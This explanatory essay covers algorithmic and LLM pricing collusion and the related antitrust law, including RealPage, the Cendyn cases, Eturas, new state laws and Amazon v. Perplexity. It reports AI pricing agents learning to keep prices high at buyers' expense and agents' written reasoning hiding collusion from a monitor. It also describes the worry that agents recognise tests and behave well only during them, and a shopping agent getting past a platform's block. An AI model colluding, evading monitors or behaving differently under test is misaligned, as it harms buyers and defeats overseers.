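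Suppose B responds by charging $1.473 in the next period and then goes back to $1.925. A's best reply to the low price is to match it, so both earn $22.30 in that period. Over the two periods A earns $63.45, compared with $67.50 if it had left its price alone. If A has learned to expect this punishment, it will keep its price up without the sellers needing to discuss it.

Researchers usually measure collusion by the profit gain:

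profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0 means competition and a gain of 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. If each seller earns $30, the gain is 7.70/11.45, or 0.67.

The measure can mislead when prices go too high. If both sellers charged $2.40, so many buyers would leave that each seller would earn only $20.14, and the profit gain would be −0.19. Judged by the gain alone, the sellers would look fiercely competitive, even though buyers were paying 63% more than the competitive price, so prices need to be checked as well. In a real market, nobody knows exactly what competitive profits would be, so outsiders can rarely calculate the gain.

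### Programs that start from nothing

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that fairly simple programs could learn to punish price cuts by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation. Their programs had 15 prices to choose from, and a situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged last time, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, cells. After each period the program updated one cell:

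new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this period + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation).

Here *α* sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and *δ* is the weight on future profit, which was 0.95 in the main experiment. The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time.

The last term lets a program learn the later effects of a price cut. If the rival tends to charge less after a cut, the next situation has a low estimated value, and the formula carries part of that value back to the cell for cutting. After enough repetitions, the estimate for cutting falls below the estimate for leaving the price alone.

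The programs had average profit gains of 0.7 to 0.9, depending on the settings. When one of them cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the old price. With three or four sellers, the gains were smaller but still substantial.

Two further tests support the view that punishment kept prices up. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish rivals, and their gains were small. When Calvano and colleagues reduced *δ* to 0.35, so that the programs gave much less weight to future profits, the gain fell to 0.16.

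One objection is the long training time. At typical settings the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which would take about 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. However, prices began to rise much earlier. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to resemble the real market and rivals.

### Strategy or failure to learn?

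A program might also charge a high price because it never learned that a lower one would earn more. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) tests this with bandit algorithms, which try different options and favour those that have earned the most. Two identical programs of this kind always ended up with high prices when they contained no randomness, but never did in the long run when both kept experimenting at random.

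The difference arises because two identical programs without randomness always choose the same price at the same time. Each learns only from cases where the prices match, and it earns more when both charge $1.93 than when both charge $1.47. Neither ever gets data on what it would earn by charging less than the other.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found another way that programs can reach high prices, without punishing each other. They used a simple form of Q-learning that could not learn strategies such as tit-for-tat, but the programs' experiments became linked in cycles that kept prices up.

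Buyers pay the same high price whether it results from the programs' mistakes or from the threat of punishment for undercutting, but the remedy may differ. If the price is a mistake, a rival with better software could profit by undercutting it, and competition might solve the problem. If the threat of punishment supports the price, better software could make it more stable. Calvano and colleagues found fairly good evidence that their own programs' high prices were not mistakes. In about half the sessions they studied most closely, each program was already responding to the other as profitably as it could, and in the rest there was usually very little left to gain. This finding doesn't cover every learning program, and a high price alone doesn't prove that programs are acting strategically.

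### What a prompt can do to a price

The objection about training time largely does not apply to language models, because their developers have already trained them on general text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same two-seller market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit, but not how demand worked or that its rival was software.

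The researchers tested two prompts, running each 21 times. The first repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profit. The second encouraged riskier experiments and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The reminder did not give the agents new information. When the researchers asked agents with the first prompt whether a lower price would sell more, all 20 said yes.

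Agents with the first prompt wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars, which may explain the difference. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. Its price rose by an average of about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

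The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. With the first prompt, an agent lowered its price by only about 1 cent on average after its rival cut by 10 cents. In the example above, a response that small would leave A's price cut very profitable. The agents may have reacted more strongly to larger cuts, but their own reluctance to start a price war seems to have mattered at least as much as anything their rivals did.

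The result has held up with newer models, though less strongly. In February 2026 the team gave the first prompt to GPT-5.2. Average profit was 27.19, which is 43% of the way from the competitive level of 22.29 to the monopoly level of 33.75. The team's 2025 follow-up found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. In another 2025 test, the team told GPT-4 agents that profit now was better than profit later, which should have made punishment less of a threat. Prices barely changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

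A regulator who read either of the original prompts would find nothing about cooperating with a competitor. A careful shopkeeper wouldn't learn much by asking the model, either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

### When the sellers use different models

Most of these experiments paired an agent with a copy of itself. Real competitors may buy software from different companies, and two different models might settle on a price less easily. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this in a market with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four developers, set to its lowest reasoning level. Each combination played 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05.

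| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 |

Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. The average gain was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with one of each model came closest to competition, but that result is uncertain once Lee corrects for having tested seven mixtures.

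The four GPT agents had the lowest profit gain and the highest prices. Their prices drifted upwards and never settled, which hurt both buyers and sellers. In 4 of the 20 Gemini runs, all four agents stayed at their opening price of $3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, while describing this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Lee's agents rarely punished undercutting once prices had settled. After period 30, Gemini agents lowered their price after 22% of new undercuts, and Claude agents after 18%. If all four sellers charged the monopoly price, one that dropped to $1.50 would raise its profit by about 70% until the others responded, so these high prices look fragile. A more capable agent might undercut rivals that are slow to respond, but it might also be better at punishing undercutting. Lee studied the cheapest models, so we can't tell from these results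 which is more likely.

Gemini set the highest opening prices and did the most to keep prices up, but when it shared a market with Claude or DeepSeek, those agents charged slightly less and earned more. A rule that penalized whoever raised the price first would therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

### Trading agents that hold back

Traders usually don't set prices, but they can collude by trading less. Suppose two trading agents both know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price they both pay by $1. If each buys 4,000, the price goes to $108 and each gains $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price stops at $106 and each gains $18,000. The investors who sell to them get $2 less per share, and the market price stays further from the share's true value.

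Each agent again has an incentive to cheat. If one buys 4,000 and the other 3,000, the price goes to $107, and the first gains $20,000 while the second gains only $15,000.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a more realistic version of this market, with learning programs as the informed traders. The programs earned more than they would have under competition by trading too little on their information, and they learned to do this in two ways.

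One way relies on punishment. The programs hold back as long as the price stays within the range they expect. If it moves too far, they trade aggressively for a while, and everyone's profits fall. This works only if the price reveals what the other traders did. In the example, an agent that sees $107 instead of $106 knows that its rival bought more, unless random orders from others also move the price by a dollar or two. Dou and colleagues found the punishment strategy when there was little random trading and many investors paid no attention to information about the asset's value.

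Under other conditions, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. A program might try buying 4,000 shares just as random orders push the price against it. It records a poor result and stops buying that many, so it never gets the further results that would correct its estimate. When a cautious trade does well by luck, the program repeats it, and later results correct the estimate. Over time the programs reject too many aggressive trades. Programs built in the same way share this bias, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that it persists even in efficient markets.

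The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", pointing out that the researchers themselves deny any agreement, communication or intent. His objection is reasonable for the second mechanism, in which no agent punishes another. The first mechanism fits the usual definition of collusion in economics, which requires a system of rewards and punishments but no agreement. Other investors get worse prices under both mechanisms.

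The results apply best to large traders with private information. An agent that buys $200 of Ford stock for a Robinhood customer barely moves the price, so it has nothing to gain by buying less.

### Petrol stations in Germany

All of these markets are much simpler than real ones. The same sellers compete in every period, they see each other's prices exactly, and no new seller enters to undercut them. Prices stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and gave one seller a better product, but those changes still leave out most of what a real shop deals with.

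Petrol stations fairly closely match the simple model. They sell nearly identical products, change prices often and compete with a few neighbours, and German stations must report their prices to a public database. A 2024 study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, which Lee summarizes, compared profit margins before and after German stations adopted pricing software. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted it but not when only one did.

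That pattern fits programs that learned to avoid undercutting each other much better than software that only helped each station understand its own customers, which should have benefited a single adopter too. The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They also could not inspect the programs, so they could not distinguish learned punishment from the learning failures described above, or from software designed to avoid price wars.

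The study also concerns software that predates language models. Fish and colleagues cite broader but less specific research from 2026, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Better knowledge of what each customer will pay could have the same effect without collusion.

### Fines for simulated sellers

If collusion arises from how agents interact, one remedy is to change the rules of the market they share. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Institutional AI* with two language-model agents that each decided how much of two products to make. Agents in this market collude by dividing it up, each leaving one product mostly to the other.

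The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, each agent's prompt banned it. In the third, a separate program monitored the market after every round and applied a published list of penalties. It began with a warning, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and could then suspend a seller. Agents that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits to reduce their fines.

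Half of the runs without rules ended in severe collusion. With the written ban, 44% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Agents based on GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it. Under the published penalties, 5.6% of runs ended in severe collusion.

The penalties work on the same principle as ordinary fines. Collusion stops paying when

chance of detection × size of the penalty ≥ profit from collusion.

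If colluding earns a seller an extra $1,000 and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least $4,000 to cancel out the expected gain. This works even if the agents give the rule itself no weight, as long as they seek profit and factor the penalty into their decisions.

The program relied heavily on penalties. It issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or other penalty. It also looked for collusion using much the same measures of market division that the researchers used to judge its success. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to keep those measures low while colluding in some other way. In a real market, two firms may also specialize because each is better at making one product, so an enforcer would sometimes fine firms that were specializing for efficiency. An online marketplace could run such a scheme because it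 sees every seller's prices and sales, but it may also earn more commission when prices are high.

### A test before an agent can set prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes requiring AI agents that reason step by step to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. The researchers mainly used a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They started two copies near the competitive price in the two-seller market and told them to maximize profit. The average profit gain over 300 periods was 0.44.

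Telling the agents to avoid collusion raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90, although the profit gain fell to 0.19. Adding a definition of a cartel from Wikipedia raised the price to $2.07. The model seems to have misinterpreted the instructions. The larger GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better, so a ban in the prompt may work better than these figures suggest.

The researchers altered the small model's internal calculations directly, which let them move its profit gain anywhere from 0.01 to 0.78. More worryingly, when another model read the agents' written reasoning and estimated the chance that they were colluding, its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34% throughout. A regulator who relied on the agents' explanations would have missed the difference.

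The proposed certificate would therefore depend on the prices and profits an agent produces. Its main conditions are:

- the tests stay secret and change often, so that developers cannot train a model to pass them;
- the agent must price close to the competitive level, since low profits alone could come from prices that are far too high;
- it faces many kinds of opponent, including copies of itself and agents known to collude;
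- the certificate covers one fixed prompt template, and any later change to the prompt or the model cancels it.

One objection is that forbidding software from matching a competitor's prices is unfair, because people may lawfully do so. The researchers reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain, and that this reason doesn't apply if software can sustain it easily. The argument is persuasive for a market full of such agents, though the evidence that they can do this easily still comes almost entirely from simulations.

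An agent might also recognize the test and behave well only while it lasts. The researchers compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleanly only in emissions tests. They suggest examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognized a test, but that would require access to the model itself.

Requiring a new certificate whenever the prompt or model changes would be hard on small firms. Fish and colleagues found that a few harmless-looking words in the prompt changed prices considerably, which justifies tying a certificate to the prompt. But a shopkeeper who rewrote the instructions for a summer sale would need a new certificate, as would everyone using a model whose developer updates it every month.

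Testing against many opponents also takes a lot of work, because results can depend on the combination of models in the market. In Lee's experiment, the profit gain in markets with Gemini agents ranged from 0.02 to 0.92 depending on which other models were present. Four models can fill a four-seller market in 35 combinations, of which Lee tested 11. With 20 models, there would be 8,855 combinations.

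## RealPage and what antitrust law counts as an agreement

No US or European authority requires sellers to certify their pricing software in advance. Antitrust law applies only once the software is in use, and usually only if someone can prove that rivals made an agreement. The best-known US case about pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company that recommends rents to landlords. Its customers could influence each other's rents without speaking to each other, because the software used private data from all of them.

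### How RealPage recommended a rent

Landlords record applications, leases and renewals in property management software. RealPage's pricing products, AIRM and YieldStar, collected these records and occupancy forecasts from competing landlords, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). In AIRM, one model predicted whether a prospective tenant would apply for an apartment, and two others predicted whether a current tenant would renew. The software used these predictions to estimate supply and demand at a building, then recommended a rent for each type of apartment. It used rivals' private data both to train the models and to calculate individual rents.

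Some features, called guardrails, overrode the models. The department alleged that the software set a floor and a ceiling based on competitors' data, and that its recommendations could rise above the ceiling but not fall below the floor. Suppose the range is $1,800 to $2,200 and the models calculate a rent of $1,700 in a weak month. The software recommends $1,800 instead. If the models calculate $2,300 in a strong month, the software recommends the full $2,300. The average recommendation over the two months is $2,050, compared with $2,000 from the models alone.

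The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, they alleged that the landlords had agreed to share private data through RealPage, and that each landlord had agreed with RealPage to use software that both knew would align rents. As evidence, the department cited a phrase that RealPage and landlords both used, about a rising tide lifting all ships, and meetings at which competing landlords discussed pricing strategy. The plaintiffs separately accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for rent-setting software.

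How widely landlords used the software also mattered, since a handful of them using it could hardly change a city's rents. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, WSOC-TV reports.

RealPage's lawyer, quoted in *New limits for a rent algorithm* (2025), replied that the private data led to lower rents, because tenants typically pay less than the advertised rent. The data may have had that effect, but this doesn't explain why the upper guardrails were looser than the lower ones.

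### What RealPage agreed to change

RealPage settled with the department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. The main terms are:

- when it calculates a building's rent, the software may use only the owner's private data and public information, with narrow exceptions;
- RealPage may train models on other landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease;
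- recommendations must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can exceed the ceiling, and each landlord sets that percentage;
- a monitor, whom the department chooses and RealPage pays, checks compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months.

If the landlord in the example chose 5%, the weak month's recommendation could fall to $1,710 and the average would be $2,005. The department may also inspect RealPage's code, the kind of access trading firms fought to prevent under Regulation AT.

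The age limit reflects the length of a typical lease. Most leases run for 12 months and only about 7% run longer, so year-old data reveal little about what a rival is charging now. Holt, Phibbs and colleagues at Hogan Lovells conclude in *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information* that the department will judge the age of data market by market. Hotel room prices change daily, so a far shorter limit would be enough if the only aim were to hide current prices.

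A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The government had defended it against criticism from a group that favours tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). The settlement lasts seven years, though the Justice Department can end it after four. North Carolina's case continues, and a group of states disputes RealPage's argument that the federal deal leaves them nothing to sue over (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

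Renters received money through separate class actions, in which a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Because these cases settled, no trial has tested whether landlords who used the software had made an illegal agreement.

### Two lawsuits over hotel prices

Appeals courts have addressed that question in two suits against Cendyn, whose software recommends hotel room prices. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, visitors to Las Vegas sued the company and several hotel owners. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the defendants.

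The opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, reproduced on FindLaw, depends partly on the visitors' decision to drop their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software. That claim would have been hard to prove because the hotels adopted the software at different times over about ten years. The visitors argued instead that the hotels' separate licences had together raised prices.

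The court held that the licences did not restrain competition for hotel rooms. Each hotel could reject the recommendations, buy other software and undercut its neighbours. The judges compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that casino guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for late check-out, but each would still want to win guests from the others.

The comparison is less convincing for software that comes close to choosing the price. The visitors alleged that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate for its recommendations, and hotels could put the program on autopilot. The court left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding authority over its prices. That question applies more directly to a hotel that lets an AI agent set prices without approving them than it did to the Las Vegas hotels. The court also said its analysis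 might change if a vendor shared hotels' confidential data.

The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the ruling exempts shared pricing software from the rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

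Three months later, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), the Third Circuit revived a suit over Atlantic City hotels' use of Cendyn's software. It was the first federal appeals ruling to let a claim of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). These guests did allege an agreement among the hotels. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, the hotels are the spokes, and the agreement among the hotels is the rim.

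Guests rarely have direct evidence that the hotels agreed with one another. The court therefore lets them infer an agreement from similar behaviour by the hotels together with "plus factors", such as a motive to fix prices or conduct that would make no sense for a hotel acting alone. The guests alleged that casino-hotels had long kept rooms cheap to bring in gamblers. A hotel that raised its rates alone would risk losing those gamblers, but it could raise rates safely if it expected its rivals to follow the same software's recommendations.

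The allegations about data also mattered. The trial judge had found that the complaint did not allege that the hotels' private data were pooled. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the Third Circuit disagreed because the complaint described the software as processing each hotel's data "along with" its competitors'.

*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible conflict between the courts that could reach the Supreme Court. The conflict is narrower than it looks, because the Las Vegas visitors had not alleged pooled data and had given up the claim that the Third Circuit reinstated for the Atlantic City guests, who still have to prove it.

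The Justice Department takes a broader view of agreement than the Ninth Circuit. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, have argued that a vendor can invite rivals to act together and that each rival can accept by signing up. The idea goes back to a 1939 Supreme Court case in which a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter of demands, with all eight names on it. Each distributor could see that the others had received it, and the court inferred an agreement when they complied.

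In July 2026 the Justice Department applied a similar theory in a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) alleges that landlords agreed with RealPage to align their pricing by adopting and using its software, knowing its likely effect. This allegation is hard to reconcile with *Gibson*, although the RealPage case also involves shared private data, which *Gibson* did not.

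### A message to Lithuanian travel agents

EU law forbids both agreements between rivals and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The EU's Court of Justice applied the concept of concerted practices to shared software in its *Eturas* judgment of January 2016.

Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. In August 2009 its administrator sent them a message through the system saying it would cap online discounts at 3%. The software then automatically cut larger discounts to 3%, though an agency could take extra steps to offer more. The agencies had not discussed the cap with one another, and some said they had never read the message.

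The court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about it. But if other evidence showed that an agency knew, a court could presume it had taken part in a concerted practice. The agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the cap, reporting it to the authorities or showing that it had regularly given bigger discounts.

An agency could therefore break EU law by reading a message and doing nothing. Under US law, the agencies' silence might also support an inference of agreement, as it did for the film distributors, but a plaintiff would have to prove more. Under *Eturas*, someone at each firm must still have known about the cap. If only an AI agent had read the message, a court would have to decide whether the AI's knowledge counted as the agency's.

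The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm like an employee or consultant working under a firm's control, so the firm can't avoid liability by blaming the software. The firm is therefore responsible for its agent's conduct, but it is liable only if that conduct is illegal.

### How far liability reaches

The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke identified four ways software can support high prices, ranging from an open conspiracy to a market in which rivals have had no contact.

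| What sellers do | US law, Section 1 | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on prices and software applies them | Illegal | Illegal |
| Rivals use one provider's pricing software | Illegal if they agreed to use it together; disputed if each signed up separately | Illegal if they knew of a common restriction and went along with it |
| Each seller's own software anticipates rivals' responses | Legal | Legal |
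| Separate agents learn to keep prices high | Probably legal | Probably legal |

In an early example of the simplest kind of price-fixing agreement, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the US in 2015 to agreeing on prices with competitors and writing code to apply them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined another poster seller, Trod, over a similar arrangement in 2016. Both cases depended on messages between people, and the software only made the cartels easier to run.

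Software that anticipates rivals' responses can keep prices high without the firms exchanging messages. Suppose two online shops each buy a kettle for $20, charge $30 and sell 50 a day, for a daily profit of $500 each. If one cuts its price to $27 and the other takes a day to respond, the first sells 90 that day and earns $630. Now suppose the other shop's software matches any lower price within a minute. The cheaper kettles attract a few extra buyers, so each shop sells 55, but the first earns only $385. If the first shop can foresee this, it will leave its price at $30. Both US and EU law allow firms to respond intelligently to each other, which is all these two shops have done.

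Agents that learn to keep prices high, as in the experiments, are harder to classify because their owners may not know about it. A US court would look for a meeting of minds and probably find none. An EU court would look for direct or indirect contact between the firms, which agents could conceivably supply by signalling through prices, for example by posting increases at 3 a.m. that only other software would notice. In the early 1990s the Justice Department accused US airlines of negotiating through a shared fare database by announcing future fares and withdrawing them if rivals did not follow. The airlines settled. But most agents in the experiments only set prices, which rivals are entitled to see.

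### New laws in California and New York

The governors of both states signed laws on pricing software in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data, public or private, to influence a price or other commercial term. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends.

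The new California law's ban on conspiracies adds little, because the state's antitrust law already covered them. Its change to what a complaint must contain may matter more. A federal court can dismiss a complaint if independent decisions would explain the firms' behaviour just as well. Under the new law, a complaint need only make a conspiracy plausible, and need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This applies to every claim under the state's main antitrust statute, whether or not it involves an algorithm. More plaintiffs should therefore reach discovery, where they can demand the defendants' emails and code. Defendants will probably argue that federal courts must apply their own pleading standard even to California claims.

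New York's law covers only rental housing but goes further on what counts as an agreement. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analysing them, and recommending rents or other terms. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on the software's recommendations count as colluding, even if they have never contacted one another. If Nevada had such a law for hotels, the Las Vegas visitors would not have needed to show that the hotels had agreed with one another.

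RealPage sued New York's attorney general in November 2025, before the law took effect. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment by banning recommendations based on public information. The argument has some basis, since the Supreme Court has treated the sale of data as protected speech, and a recommendation that a landlord can ignore looks more like advice than a transaction. But the Constitution does not protect speech that is part of an illegal agreement, so the dispute is partly about whether a state may define landlords as having an agreement when they follow the same adviser.

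### Should some pricing rules be illegal in themselves?

In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that antitrust enforcers stop looking for an agreement when software sets prices. He argued that the law focuses on communication between people because nobody can see a manager's strategy. A pricing program contains its strategy, so an investigator can read the code or feed the program invented prices and watch how it responds. Harrington would prohibit programs that reward a rival for keeping prices high and punish it for cutting them.

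To draw up the list of prohibited rules, researchers would train many programs in simulated markets, then look for features that appear when prices are high but not when they are competitive. They would then check whether banning those features lowers prices and how much it reduces efficiency.

Others think existing law is enough. In a 2017 speech Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chairman of the FTC, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect every firm's confidential prices and tell them all what to charge, software may not do so either. This is a good test for RealPage, but it is less helpful for separate agents that learn to collude, because they have no shared intermediary.

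Some authorities can act even where there is no agreement. The FTC can act against "unfair methods of competition", though a federal appeals court ruled in 1984 that the agency must show at least an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. An owner who told an agent only to maximize profit would have a strong defence on both points.

Britain has a better tool for this problem, the market investigation, which lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) order changes to a whole market without showing that any firm broke the law. In a 2014 cement investigation, the CMA's predecessor found that the market's structure and the producers' conduct made coordination easier. It made one large producer sell a plant and restricted the letters in which producers announced price rises. In a market full of pricing agents, the CMA could in principle slow down price changes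 or limit what data sellers see. These investigations take a year or more, so they suit lasting problems. In a 2021 paper, the CMA treated it as a real possibility that algorithms could learn to collude, but found it unclear how likely this was. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. The European Commission considered one in 2020 but dropped it.

The main objection to Harrington's ban is that it could also prohibit ordinary competition. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals when it sets prices. The kettle shops' matching software keeps the price at $30, but each time it acts it lowers a price, and a customer who saw only the price cut would call it competition.

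Harrington's ban could be narrowed to programs that punish price cuts. If a rival cuts its price from $30 to $27 and then returns to $30, a program that does the same has only matched it. But a program that drops to $22 and stays there for a week after the rival has returned to $30 is hard to explain except as punishment. Banning only the second kind of program would affect few honest sellers. However, the ban wouldn't cover software that only matches prices, and it might miss language models too. The GPT-4 agents in the experiments hardly punished price cuts and still earned close to monopoly profits. A ban on the high prices themselves would cover these agents, but a firm can't easily know in advance whether its agent's prices will be too high.

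### When rivals rent the same AI model

Suppose thirty kettle shops each rent the same general-purpose AI model and tell it to maximize profit. No shop knows what the others use, and the developer passes no data between them. *Gibson* suggests that sharing a supplier is not enough for liability, even if prices rise. Under *Eturas*, the shops would have to know about a common restriction, and the developer has announced none. The model might meet California's definition of a common pricing algorithm if it reads rivals' public prices, but a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

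Small changes to these facts could create liability. If the developer trained the next version on the shops' private costs and planned prices, its position would be much like RealPage's. The large developers generally promise business customers not to do this. Liability could also arise if a pricing company built a product on the model and advertised that it works best when competitors use it too. For a shop that signed up after reading the advertisement, it would be much like the letter sent to the film distributors.

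One term of the RealPage settlement addresses shared models more directly. A new building has too little history for the software to estimate demand, so RealPage substitutes data from another building or an artificial demand curve. The Justice Department explains that the term bars competing buildings with different owners from using the same substitute, even if it is an artificial curve made without any private data. If two landlords price from the same curve, their rents will tend to move together, and the settlement treats that as a problem in itself. RealPage can comply because it knows which buildings compete, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know which of its customers compete with each other.

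The proposed settlement with Willow Bridge might even cover a chatbot. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) restricts any outside software or service that generates or recommends rents, and excludes only general-purpose spreadsheets such as Excel. The drafters were probably thinking of RealPage's competitors. Read literally, though, the judgment would require Willow Bridge to give the department 30 days' notice if an employee regularly asked an AI model what to charge for a two-bedroom apartment. Willow Bridge would also need the model's developer to certify that the model complied with limits on the use of other landlords' private data. A developer that trained its model on trillions of words from many sources might be unable to sign.

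## Amazon v. Perplexity and a shopping agent's right of access

Shoppers' agents could make it harder for sellers to keep prices high, because an agent can check twenty shops almost as easily as one. This works only if the shops let the agent in. Amazon argued in court that an agent may not enter a customer's account without Amazon's permission, even at the customer's request. In August 2026, the first federal appeals court to consider that argument rejected it, but the ruling covered only anti-hacking law.

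### What Comet did in customers' accounts

Perplexity, an AI company best known for its search engine, makes a web browser called Comet. Comet works much like Google Chrome but has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can log in to a user's Amazon account, browse products and start a purchase.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI agents into its store. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it, and Amazon then complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive in September.

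Amazon also wanted the agent to identify itself. A browser sends every website a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software requesting the page. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have revealed the Assistant and allowed Amazon to block it. The refusal made commercial sense because Amazon had no duty to admit an agent that identified itself, but it also meant Amazon could not easily tell the agent from the customer. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human shopper, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

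Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It called Comet's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", and Perplexity called Amazon's threats bullying, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

### An injunction that never took effect

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA is a criminal law, but a company can also sue under it. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026) sets out what Amazon had to prove about Perplexity:

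- it intentionally accessed a computer;
- it had no authorisation, or went beyond the access it had;
- it obtained information as a result;
- it caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

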